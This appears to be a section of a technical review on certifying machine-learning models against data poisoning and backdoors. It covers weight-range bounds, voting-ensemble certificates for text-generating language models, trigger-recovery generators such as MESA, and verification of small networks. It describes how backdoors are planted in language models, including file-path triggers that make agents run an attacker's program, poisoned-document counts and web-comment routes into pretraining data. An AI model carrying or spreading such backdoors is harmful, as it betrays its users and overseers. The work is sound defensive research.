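All the methods in this section so far give probabilistic certificates. Another approach follows a single training run and bounds every weight it could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach. FullCert (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses the same basic idea and covers changes to the training data and the test input together.

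At each step of training, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. To allow for poisoning, the defender tracks a range for each weight instead of a single value. Each range initially contains only the weight's starting value. At every step, the defender calculates the gradients that the permitted poisoned examples could cause and widens the ranges to include every possible result. The final ranges contain every network that the attacker could have produced.

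The defender then classifies a test input using these ranges instead of exact weights, much as CROWN-IBP uses ranges for the input. If the input is also a range, the calculation covers triggers. If the network predicts the same class for all weights and inputs in the ranges, the certificate is deterministic. The defender needs neither an ensemble nor repeated training, and can use the same weight ranges for any number of test inputs.

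But the ranges tend to grow much faster than the real uncertainty. For example, if a weight w has a gradient of w − 3 and the step size is 0.1, each update changes w to w − 0.1(w − 3), which equals 0.9w + 0.3. If two training runs start with weights 0.01 apart, the gap shrinks by a tenth at every step and almost disappears after 100 steps. Simple range arithmetic, however, treats w and its gradient as independent and adds the uncertainty in the update to the uncertainty in w, so the range grows by a tenth at every step. After 100 steps, a range that started 0.01 wide is about 138 wide, which makes the certificate useless.

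Tighter bounds slow this growth by tracking how the gradient depends on the weights, but they take more computation. An ordinary image classifier has millions of weights and takes thousands of steps to train. Sosnin and colleagues applied their method to data on energy use, medical images and driving, while the FullCert experiments used only two datasets. Saxena and colleagues list FullCert among methods that work only for simple training procedures or narrow types of attack. The approach is most plausible for small models and short training runs, such as adjusting the last layers of a network the defender already trusts.

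## Do the guarantees extend to language models that generate text?

The certificates described so far suit models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Even TextGuard, which works on text, only assigns labels. A language model that writes text makes a long series of choices, producing tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker published the first poisoning certificates for language models that generate text, based on voting among sub-models trained on separate parts of the data. The certificates cover the data used in post-training, the stage that adapts a language model to follow instructions, call tools or match human preferences. They hold only if the pre-trained model that every sub-model starts from is clean.

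### Why a classifier's certificate fails

Suppose 20 sub-models generate a laboratory instruction by voting on each token, and the result begins "Add 2.3 g". If the vote for the "3" has a radius of 7, seven poisoned examples cannot change that token as long as the text before it is still "Add 2.". But if the vote for "Add" has a radius of 2, three poisoned examples may be enough to replace it with "Heat". The sub-models then continue from different text, and the radius of 7 no longer protects the dose.

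The defender could instead treat each possible response as a class and have the sub-models vote once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Two sub-models will rarely write identical responses, so the winner is unlikely to lead by enough votes for a useful guarantee.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. A response is stable against r changes to the training data if no such changes can alter any of its tokens. The defender computes a radius for each token and takes the smallest. This is sound because, if r changes cannot alter the first token, the vote on the second follows the same text as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

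Stability is often a stronger guarantee than the defender needs. Cleaning advice that begins "To sanitise the counter" instead of "You should clean the counter" does no harm, but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. Validity means that r changes cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful text that the defender has named in advance, so harmless changes of wording don't count against the certificate.

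Validity is limited because the attacker can also change the wording. "Mix bleach with ammonia" and "add ammonia to the bleach" need separate certificates, and nobody can list every harmful sentence.

### Counting the votes a harmful token needs

Targeted Partition Aggregation computes how many votes an attacker must move to make one chosen token win. Suppose the text so far is "Mix the bleach with", and the 20 sub-models split 10 for "water", 6 for "cold", 3 for "warm" and 1 for "ammonia". Assume that "water" wins every tie and "ammonia" loses every tie. The attacker does best by always taking a vote from whichever token is in the lead:

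| Votes moved | water | cold | warm | ammonia | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | water |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | water |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | cold |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | ammonia |

The attacker first moves four votes from "water" to "ammonia", which leaves "water" level with "cold". After that, the attacker has to reduce both. "Ammonia" wins after six moves, so the validity radius is 5. Comparing "ammonia" with "water" alone would give a radius of only 4, because five moved votes put "ammonia" ahead of "water" by 6 to 5. The stability radius of the same vote is 2, since three moved votes could change the winner from "water" to "cold".

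In general, let n_t be the number of votes for the target and n_c the number for each other token c. If the target loses ties, it can win after r changes only if

Σ max(0, n_c − (n_t + r − 1)) ≤ r.

The left side counts the votes the attacker must take from tokens that would otherwise match or beat the target. In the example, this count is 6 for r = 5, which is too many, and 4 for r = 6.

The formula in Ghitu and Wicker's paper starts from the votes the target already has and never subtracts them, so it can overstate the radius when the target begins with several votes. If their experiments used the same formula, some of the validity results below are too high.

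To certify against a harmful phrase, the defender gives the sub-models the prompt and the part of the phrase before each token, then checks whether that token could win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all the tokens. This is stricter than necessary, because the attacker has to win every vote, so the phrase is as hard to force as its hardest token.

### Phrases and conversations

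Voting on every token is slow, since all the sub-models must finish one token before any can start the next. In the phrase version, each sub-model writes several tokens independently, and the ensemble then votes on the phrases. With five-token phrases, checking validity took about a fifth of the computation and gave similar guarantees. With much longer phrases, the votes would be spread across many different candidates. Phrases later in a response had larger radii than earlier ones, partly because the sub-models tended to give the same stock refusals.

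A conversation is harder to attack than a single answer, because the poisoned model has to repeat the harmful answer if a user doubts the cleaning advice and asks "Are you sure?" Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify several prompts together, as in the collective certificates for classifiers.

### Results for tool calls and preference training

The largest experiment tested tool calls, in which a model names an outside program and the values to send it. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on each. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful. The median radius was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, the most that 500 sub-models can certify. This radius covers only 124 altered examples, because each one again counts as two changes.

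The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. At least half the votes were almost unanimous, even though a third of the answers were wrong. Much of this agreement probably comes from the shared starting model, since each sub-model was fine-tuned on only 100 examples of its own.

Training took less than two hours on one graphics card, but each response took about 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the sub-models at once would remove the delay but would require far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers of each sub-model made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

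For preference training, the data consisted of pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred. Ghitu and Wicker divided them into 20 parts and tested three language models with one to four billion parameters. As the harmful text for each prompt, they used a helpful but potentially unsafe response from the dataset. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Guarantee | Method | 1 change | 9 changes |
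|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable | Plain vote | 86–95% | 10–46% |
| | Run-off vote | 100% | 42–62% |
| Average stable tokens | Plain vote | 5.8–6.3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| | Run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 | 0.8–1.3 |
| First harmful token ruled out | One prompt at a time | 100% | 26–55% |
| | 100 prompts together | 100% | 93–99% |
| Average harmful tokens ruled out | One prompt at a time | 20–25 | 8–9 |
| | 100 prompts together | 26–27 | 21–23 |

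Stability therefore reaches about eight tokens, or a few words, against a single change, and only about one token against nine.

The validity results above 90% are harder to believe, because nine poisoned sub-models make up almost half of every vote, whichever prompts the attacker chooses. For one model, certifying 100 prompts together raised first-token validity from 26% to 95.5% at nine changes but barely changed stability (9.6% and 9.4%). As printed, the optimisation problem allows the attacker to use only sub-models that already vote for the harmful token, which the proof correctly describes as useless to the attacker. If the code contains the same reversal, the certified figures are far too high. The printed stability problem also contains it, but the stability results look normal, so the mistake may be only in the text.

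Ghitu and Wicker also report that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, is much more secure than preference training, but they did not test the two under the same conditions. The supervised experiment had 500 parts and short, standardised answers, while the preference experiment had 20 parts and open-ended conversation.

### A measured attack, and the place of triggers

The certificates for preference training cover at most nine changes, but the ensemble also resisted a much larger attack. Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured the attack's success as the increase in such mentions over a clean model. The ensemble reduced this increase in all 24 comparisons, though the single model's increase was already below 15% in 11 of them.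 In the three cases where the single model's increase was between 40% and 49%, the ensemble reduced it to below 6%.

This result has no proof because the poisoned examples almost certainly reached all 20 parts. Part of the drop may come from shorter training. Each sub-model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the sub-models had less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

Ghitu and Wicker treat a trigger as a possible result of poisoning and do not separately allow the attacker to alter the prompt. Their certificates therefore give only the narrower guarantee of the plain vote, which compares answers to the same triggered input. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

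Some triggers, however, don't require the attacker to tamper with the prompt. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". An employee of the targeted company might type such a path during ordinary work. The narrower guarantee is enough against this kind of trigger, because the attacker has not altered the prompt.

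### How many sub-models would 250 documents require?

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The trigger made their models write gibberish, and Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

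To certify a token against 250 inserted documents, the ensemble needs a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if the winner loses ties. Even a unanimous ensemble needs about 500 sub-models. The tool-calling ensemble has a radius of 249, one document short of this target. If the winner received 80% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the defender would need 835 sub-models.

Training 500 sub-models is feasible when fine-tuning a small model, as the tool-calling experiment showed, but dividing pre-training data that many ways would leave each sub-model too little text to train a large model. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Divided into 501 parts, that text would provide about 519 million tokens for each sub-model, enough for 26 million parameters at the same ratio. The smallest model in the study had about 23 times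 as many parameters.

A much smaller ensemble might work in practice. The proof assumes that one poisoned document can control a sub-model, but 100 were not enough to backdoor any of the models tested. At that rate, an attacker who had to backdoor six of 11 sub-models would need more than 600 poisoned documents, although the vote certifies robustness to at most five. This estimate assumes that sub-models trained on less text are no easier to poison, which the study did not test below 600 million parameters.

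More harmful backdoors may also require far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command:

- With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded after the clean training.
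- With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts.
- With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model when the trigger was a file path, but only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

The tests with fewer documents were single training runs, and results at 0.1% varied widely between runs. Certifying against 500,000 documents would take about a million sub-models, each trained on roughly 100,000 of the collection's 100 billion tokens.

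*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the success of backdoors in tool calls depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000. If the same threshold applied to the tool-calling models above, a certificate for 249 changes would rule out only attacks too small to work on an undefended model.

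An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who post comments on web pages and estimates that about 0.13% of such attempts would succeed. Placing 250 documents would therefore require posting on roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which an attacker could do with automated commenting.

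### Later defences for language models

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, object that a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not cover the common danger of a dishonest supplier corrupting all the data it delivers. They fine-tune one model on each supplier's data and combine the models' predictions, in one version by using the lowest probability that any of them gives each token. They then train a new model on responses generated by the combined models. The new model runs alone, which avoids the delay of running an ensemble. It kept the skills common to the suppliers' data and lost much of the unwanted behaviour, but the method has no certificate.

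*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives a partial guarantee for preference training when an attacker reverses up to K preferences. Its method removes the K most influential pairs, or reduces their weight, and limits how far the remaining attack can bias the training updates. The guarantee does not cover the text the model later generates.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee for complete responses. The defender has k models, of which at least s are safe, but doesn't know which. A randomly chosen model writes a response, and every model computes the probability that it would have written the same text. The defender accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, the system abstains.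 The risk of a harmful response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

Suppose a trigger makes one of k = 3 models write a harmful response half the time, while the other two would each write it once in a million attempts. With s = 2 and R = 10, the system produces that response at most once in 100,000 attempts. The guarantee holds for every prompt, with or without a trigger, and the defender does not have to list the harmful responses. To defeat the defence, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models.

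If each model learned from a separate part of the data, 250 poisoned documents could affect at most 250 models. Because the system can abstain, it would then need only 251 models with s = 1, about half as many as a vote requires. But Kalai and colleagues note that with s = 1 an attacker can force the system to abstain. It may also abstain frequently without any attack, because even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long response.

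*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken this protection, and proposes detecting and excluding those models. The original bound already allows for hostile models, so it should still hold under such an attack as long as at least s models are safe.

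## Can sub-models cover every working trigger, and do their sets nest in practice?

A defender who receives a finished, backdoored model can look for the triggers that work on it and retrain it to ignore them. Qiao and colleagues tried to capture the whole range of such triggers. Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), uses several sub-models, which are small networks that turn random numbers into triggers. Each sub-model should produce every trigger above its own level of effectiveness, so in theory the set for a high level lies inside the set for a lower one.

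### One planted trigger makes many others work

A 3×3 colour patch consists of 27 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The attacker plants one combination but, as described earlier, many others also work, some of them better. Qiao and colleagues call this range the valid trigger distribution, in which a trigger's weight rises with its attack success rate. The network determines which triggers work, regardless of how steeply the weight is defined to rise.

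The shape of the range depends on the planted trigger. When the attacker planted a black-and-white checkerboard, the network also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. In several examples that Qiao and colleagues selected, a search for a single trigger found a patch that looked little like the original.

Most of these patches seem to work because of the backdoor, not because small patches can fool any network. Qiao and colleagues ran MESA for all ten CIFAR-10 classes on each of their 51 backdoored networks. The generated triggers had an average success rate above 94.3% for the attacker's target class and below 5.8% for the other classes.

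Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, suggest why a backdoor planted with one trigger can be activated by many others. Before its last layer, their network reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 numbers, called features. The trigger shifts these features in roughly the same direction for most images. Because the network compresses its input so much, many other changes to the pixels can cause a similar shift. To check that the direction matters, they moved the features of 100 clean images along it without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's shift, and almost 100% at the full shift.

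They then searched for small pixel changes that push the features in this direction. With changes of up to 32/255 of the pixel range, the search moved 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images into the target class, depending on the backdoor and the network. But each image received its own change, as in ordinary evasion attacks, which also succeed against clean networks. The comparison with clean networks used the original triggers, which succeeded at about the rate of chance, so it doesn't rule out that the search would work there too. Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers an inevitable result of backdoor training, but they base this on an interpretation of the measured features, not a full proof.

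Some backdoors respond to a much wider range of triggers than others. *BELT*, an attack paper by Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), reports that ordinary patch backdoors respond to many altered versions of their triggers, and that an attacker can narrow this range. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar difference in language models fine-tuned with small sets of added weights. One backdoor, whose trigger mentioned an RFC (a numbered document about internet standards), also responded to many related phrases. Another responded only to variants of its own trigger. A defender with a reasonable-looking list of test phrases would catch the first and almost always miss the second. According to *Lilith* (2026), researchers still poorly understand when a backdoor will respond to triggers absent from its training data.

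### How MESA trains its generators

Let F(x) measure how well trigger x works, from 0 to 1. Ideally this would be the attack success rate, but that rate changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. MESA therefore pastes x on test images and uses the probability that the backdoored network gives to the target class. The defender chooses thresholds β₁ < β₂ < … < β_N and defines one set for each:

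X_i = {x : F(x) > β_i}.

If the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, a trigger with F(x) = 0.85 belongs to the first two sets but not the third. Any trigger with F(x) above 0.9 is also above 0.8, so each set lies inside the one before.

The defender cannot list the members of these sets. Even if each of the 27 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁷ patches to test. Most image generators learn from a collection of examples, but here the defender has no collection of working triggers to start from. MESA avoids the problem by testing whatever the generator produces:

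1. The generator, G_i, turns a batch of random inputs, z, into patches.
2. The defender pastes the patches on clean test images and runs the backdoored network.
3. A second small network estimates how much the patches vary with the random inputs.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the generator to reduce its loss, then repeats the process.

The loss is

L = max(0, β_i − F(G_i(z))) − α × I,

where I is the estimate from step 3. The first term penalises triggers below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a trigger with F = 0.6 costs 0.2, while triggers with F = 0.81 and F = 0.99 both cost nothing. The generator therefore has no reason to concentrate on the strongest triggers. The second term rewards variety, and α sets the size of the reward.

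Qiao and colleagues tried three values of α with the threshold at 0.8, and drew 2,000 triggers from each generator. With α = 0, the triggers gathered at a few points, because training doesn't push a generator towards other triggers once its triggers pass the threshold. With α = 10, they spread too far and their average success rate was low. The penalty for a trigger that fails completely is only 0.8, while the reward for each extra unit of estimated variety is 10. Qiao and colleagues used α = 0.1 in the main experiments and report that any value from 0.1 to 1 works.

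In theory, the reward does not guarantee that a generator fills its set. MESA needs to maximise the entropy of the triggers, which is largest when they spread evenly over the whole set. The second network instead estimates the mutual information between the random inputs and the triggers, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Qiao and colleagues treat the two quantities as equal because the generator adds no randomness of its own, which is correct for discrete outputs but not for continuous ones. If a generator moved every patch to a tenth of its original distance from some central patch, the entropy would fall sharply, but the mutual information would not change, because the inputs would still determine the patches just as precisely. In practice, a small network can probably distinguish widely spread patches more easily, which would explain why the reward still produced variety.

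### What the approximation theorem assumes

The theorem uses evenly spaced thresholds, 1/N, 2/N and so on. With ten thresholds, a trigger with F(x) = 0.73 belongs to the seven sets from 0.1 to 0.7. The estimate is therefore 7/10, or 0.7, which is within 0.1 of the true value. The "staircase" in MESA's name refers to the steps in this approximation, which get smaller as thresholds are added.

A perfect generator spreads its triggers evenly over its set, so their probability density, p_i(x), is one divided by the set's volume, V_i. Multiplying by the volume gives 1 for triggers inside the set and 0 for those outside. The sum

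Σ V_i p_i(x) / N

therefore counts the sets that contain x and divides by N, and it approaches F(x) as N grows.

To reproduce the valid trigger distribution, the defender mixes the generators, choosing each with a probability γ_i. Let f(x) be the weight of a trigger in that distribution, and let g be the rule that links this weight to its effectiveness, so that F(x) = g(f(x)). The probabilities are then

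γ_i ∝ V_i / g′(g⁻¹(β_i)).

If the weight is proportional to F, the denominator is the same for every set, and the defender chooses each generator in proportion to the volume of its set.

The proof assumes that every generator covers its set completely and evenly and produces almost nothing outside it. It also assumes that a more effective trigger always has a larger weight, with g rising at no less than some minimum rate. The thresholds must cover the range from 0 to 1 ever more densely, and the defender must know the sets' volumes. In the experiments, Qiao and colleagues used three hand-picked thresholds and mixed the generators about equally, arguing that a defence does not need an accurate copy of the distribution.

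### A trigger with only one number

Suppose a trigger is a single number x between 0 and 1, and F(x) = x. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each set runs from its threshold to 1, so the lengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Perfect generators have densities of 2, 5 and 10 on these sets.

In one dimension, volume is length, so the theorem's weights are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Only the first generator reaches triggers between 0.5 and 0.8, so the mixture's density there is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. The second generator adds 1.25 above 0.8, and the third adds another 1.25 above 0.9, so the density rises in equal steps from 1.25 to 2.5 to 3.75. With equal weights, the densities would be 0.67, 2.33 and 5.67.

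The table shows the share of generated triggers in each range. The "true share" comes from a valid trigger distribution with weights proportional to F and counts only triggers above 0.5.

| Value of x | True share | Theorem's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 52% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 57% |

The theorem's weights are inexact here because the thresholds are unevenly spaced, and the formula treats the step from 0 to 0.5 as no higher than the step from 0.8 to 0.9. Multiplying each weight by the height of its step (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) gives shares of 47%, 25% and 28%, which are close to the true ones. Equal weights put more than half of the triggers in the top tenth of the range. No choice of weights can produce a trigger below 0.5, although such triggers make up a quarter of the full distribution.

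With 27 numbers, the choice of weights can matter far more. Suppose the set above 0.9 had the same shape as the set above 0.5 but were a fifth narrower in every direction. Its volume would be 0.8²⁷, or about 0.24%, of the larger set's. The theorem's mixture would then include about one trigger from the strictest generator for every 400 from the loosest. For their mixed defence, Qiao and colleagues drew ten triggers, four from the generator with a threshold of 0.9 and three from each of the other two. This split probably suits a defender who worries most about strong triggers, but it does not match the distribution in the theorem.

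### Do the generators' outputs nest?

The sets X_i nest by definition for any network, but the generators' outputs may not nest, because MESA trains each generator separately and its loss has no term that compares one generator with another.

For example, suppose the triggers are again single numbers, but only those near 0.25 and near 0.75 work. The generator with a threshold of 0.8 might find only the group near 0.25, and the generator with a threshold of 0.9 only the group near 0.75. All their triggers would pass, yet the two outputs would not overlap. The reward for variety makes this less likely but cannot prevent it.

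Qiao and colleagues tested nesting on one planted trigger, with α = 0.1 and thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They plotted the generated triggers in two dimensions and compared the areas by eye. The area clearly grew as the threshold fell, and the area for each stricter threshold was "mostly covered" by the area for the next looser one, though the match was "not perfect". They gave no figure for the overlap and did not report this comparison for the other planted triggers.

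A two-dimensional plot can disprove nesting but cannot confirm it. These plots use principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions in which the triggers vary most and discards the other 25. Two groups of triggers can therefore overlap on the plot but be far apart in a discarded direction. But a trigger that lies outside an area on the plot also lies outside the corresponding region in all 27 dimensions. The visible gaps are therefore probably real, except for any that more samples would fill, but some of the visible overlap may not be. The plots also leave out triggers that are very close to others, so they cannot show how often a generator produces each kind.

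More samples would not necessarily help. In the example where the strictest set has 0.24% of the volume of the loosest, only about five of 2,000 evenly spread triggers from the loosest generator would fall inside the strictest set, even if the sets nested perfectly. A more direct test would be to take each trigger from a strict generator and search for a random input that makes the looser generator produce nearly the same patch.

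Gaps in the nesting are evidence of incomplete coverage. If the strictest generator produces a trigger with F = 0.95 and the generator for 0.8 cannot produce it, the second generator has missed part of its own set. But perfect nesting does not show that coverage is complete, because all three generators could find the checkerboard and miss its inverse.

If the outputs nested perfectly, the loosest generator could produce every trigger the others can, and the stricter ones would only change how often strong triggers appear. Mixing generators can extend coverage only where nesting fails. Qiao and colleagues found that the mixture did not necessarily defend better than a single generator. Its main practical advantage is that the defender does not have to guess the right threshold. A high threshold can exclude the attacker's trigger, since the 51 original triggers had success rates as low as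 92.3%. A low threshold admits so many triggers that a limited sample may not include any close to the original. Retraining on the generated triggers removed most of the backdoor's effect, but this does not show that coverage was complete, because a network that learns to ignore one patch may also ignore similar ones.

### What later generators recovered

MESA also assumes that the defender knows the size of the trigger, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls a strong assumption. *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) avoids it by letting the generator change the whole image. The generator takes a clean image instead of random numbers and produces a mask, which the defender adds to the image. The defender trains one generator for each possible target class. The loss has two parts, the size of the mask and the amount by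 which the target class's score falls short of the highest score among the other classes. After the first round, the second part counts double when it is larger than the first and half when it is smaller.

This loss favours the smallest mask that works and contains no reward for variety. GangSweep detects backdoors by checking whether different images lead to similar masks. For the attacker's target class, the masks are similar and also work on other images, whereas the masks for a clean class vary widely.

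On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues planted one, two or four white squares in the corners of the image. In another version, each poisoned image had one of two squares, chosen at random. They report that GangSweep always found the planted triggers. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that searches for one small trigger per class, found only one of two squares in the example they show.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GangSweep's generator recovers every trigger the attacker planted. Even if that is true, it is a much weaker result than finding every trigger that works, since Qiao and colleagues planted a single patch and found a range of working triggers. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many other patterns would activate the same backdoor, and GangSweep has no series of thresholds whose outputs could nest.

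In *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022) came closer to repeating MESA. They used its threshold sets and loss on four image datasets, with patches of up to 7×7 pixels, and spaced the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. They pooled the triggers from every generator with a high enough success rate. Pooling is sensible for retraining, but it cannot show whether the output for one threshold lies inside the output for another.

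Liu and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones by eye for three attacks on CIFAR-10, and found negligible differences in most pixels. This suggests that the generators can get close to the planted trigger. They did not measure how much of the remaining range the generators covered, or whether the outputs nested.

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead try to reconstruct one trigger as faithfully as possible. They report that more faithful reconstructions also lead to better repairs. Qiao and colleagues argue that a single search cannot reliably reach the original trigger when the range of working triggers is wide. Both can be right if the newer search is better at separating the original from its neighbours, but a faithful copy of the original gives little information about the other triggers that work.

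Sun and colleagues also describe a problem that grows with trigger size. On face recognition models, Neural Cleanse tended to generate the target person's face instead of the trigger. Even without a backdoor, a picture of the target class makes the network predict that class, so F is high. If MESA generated large triggers, its sets would contain such pictures too. A 3×3 patch is too small to show a recognisable object, which may be why Qiao and colleagues found so few working patches for the other classes.

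*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers in reinforcement learning agents, where a trigger is a sequence of actions. It measured the distance between triggers instead of comparing them by eye. In each setting, it compared one planted sequence with 100 recovered sequences and 100 sequences from a clean agent. The recovered sequences were consistently closer to the planted one than the clean agent's were. This does not show that the search covers every working trigger, because 100 copies of one good reconstruction would pass the same test.

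### A different use of the word "nested"

*Two Heads are Better than One* by Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) introduces Nested Product of Experts (Nested PoE), a defence for text classifiers. "Nested" here refers to how the models fit together, not to sets of triggers.

The defender trains a main model alongside several small models, each meant to learn one kind of trigger, such as rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a writing style. Another network, called a gate, sets how much weight each small model gets for a given text. This weighted group is a mixture of experts. The defender then multiplies the mixture's predicted probabilities by the main model's, which makes a product of experts with the mixture nested inside it.

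For example, suppose a poisoned film review carries the wrong label "positive". The small models have learned the trigger and give "positive" a probability of 99%, while the main model gives each label 50%. If both predictions have equal influence, their product also gives "positive" 99%. The training error is then close to zero, so training does little to make the main model learn the trigger. After training, the defender keeps only the main model.

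The small models specialise in different kinds of triggers, so no model's set of triggers has to lie inside another's. Graf and colleagues do not test the nesting that MESA's theory describes.

### Perturbation sets nest exactly

The perturbation sets in certificates do nest exactly. A dataset that an attacker can reach with at most two insertions or deletions is also within reach of one who can make five:

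S(D, 0) ⊂ S(D, 1) ⊂ S(D, 2) ⊂ …

Every image that differs from x in at most five pixels also differs from it in at most nine, so a proof for the larger set covers the smaller one. A prediction with a radius of 9 is therefore also safe against five changes, and certified accuracy can never rise as the radius grows. The defender defines these sets with an explicit rule, so no network has to learn them.

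Two perturbation sets nest only if one is at least as large as the other in every respect. Poisoning 1% of the images with a trigger of size 1 allows attacks that poisoning 2% with a trigger of size 0.5 does not, and vice versa. Sets that measure the trigger differently may also fail to nest. A limit of nine pixels allows a white 3×3 patch on a black background but not a faint shift of every pixel, while a Euclidean limit of 1 can allow the shift but not the patch.

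The more important difference is that the vote over partitions covers every member of its set without testing each one. With a radius of 9, it is safe against every possible choice of nine inserted images, because nine images can change at most nine votes. MESA has no comparable bound for triggers. It tests only the triggers that its generators produce, so it misses any strong trigger that none of them produces.

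MESA's theorem is about approximating a distribution. It doesn't certify, for any image, that adding a trigger leaves the network's prediction unchanged, either before or after retraining. A defender who knew F exactly would know which triggers work on the backdoored network, but retraining produces a different network with its own F. To certify coverage, the defender would have to prove that F is below the threshold for every patch outside the generated set, and no number of sampled triggers can prove that.

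## Can a trained model be proved free of triggers?

A proof that a finished model has no trigger must cover every possible patch, including those that a search such as MESA would miss. For patches of a given size at a given position, a trigger exists if

there is a patch τ such that, for every input x, N(x with τ) = t,

where N is the network and t is the attacker's target class. The model is free of triggers if every patch fails on at least one input.

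Evasion certification asks an easier question, because it deals with one input at a time. If a single image resists every patch, no patch works on all images, and the defender has a proof. But there may be no such image, as in this invented example with three patches and three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | works | works | fails |
| Patch B | fails | works | works |
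| Patch C | works | fails | works |

Suppose there are three images and three possible patches. Two of the patches work on each image, but no patch works on all three, so there is no trigger. Checking the images one at a time cannot prove this, because every image has a patch that works on it. The defender has to test each patch against all the images together, and a greyscale 3×3 patch has 256⁹ versions, or about 5 × 10²¹, at every position.

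### Verifying small networks

Real triggers rarely work on every input, so Pham and Sun (2022) ask in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* whether any patch reaches a given success rate, such as 90%.

Their method starts with a small set of images and tries to prove that no single patch moves all of them into the target class. At each position, it lets the patch's pixels take any value from black to white and keeps the other pixels fixed. It then uses abstract interpretation to compute limits for each neuron, much as CROWN-IBP does. These limits give conditions that a patch must meet to work on each image. If no patch at any position can meet the conditions for all the images at once, the set is safe. If some patch can, it may still fail because the limits are loose, so the method searches for a real trigger. If it finds none, the result for that set is "unknown".

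The second step uses the results for small sets to test whether a trigger with a given success rate exists. A patch with a 90% success rate works on five random images at once with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch existed, at most 41% of random sets of five could be safe. The defender keeps drawing sets until the share proved safe is clearly above or below 41%. For one small network, ruling out a trigger took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2. Pham and Sun set the error rates of this statistical test at 1%, so the result is not a deterministic proof.

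The tests covered 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits, with 3×3 patches as the possible triggers. Most networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had 1,024 neurons per layer. The first experiment used one fixed set of up to 100 images and tried each digit as the target. The absence of a patch that works on every image in the set was verified for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target (89%). Checking a small network took between 14 seconds and almost six hours. A patch that failed on even one of the images was not ruled out, and it could still be a very effective trigger.

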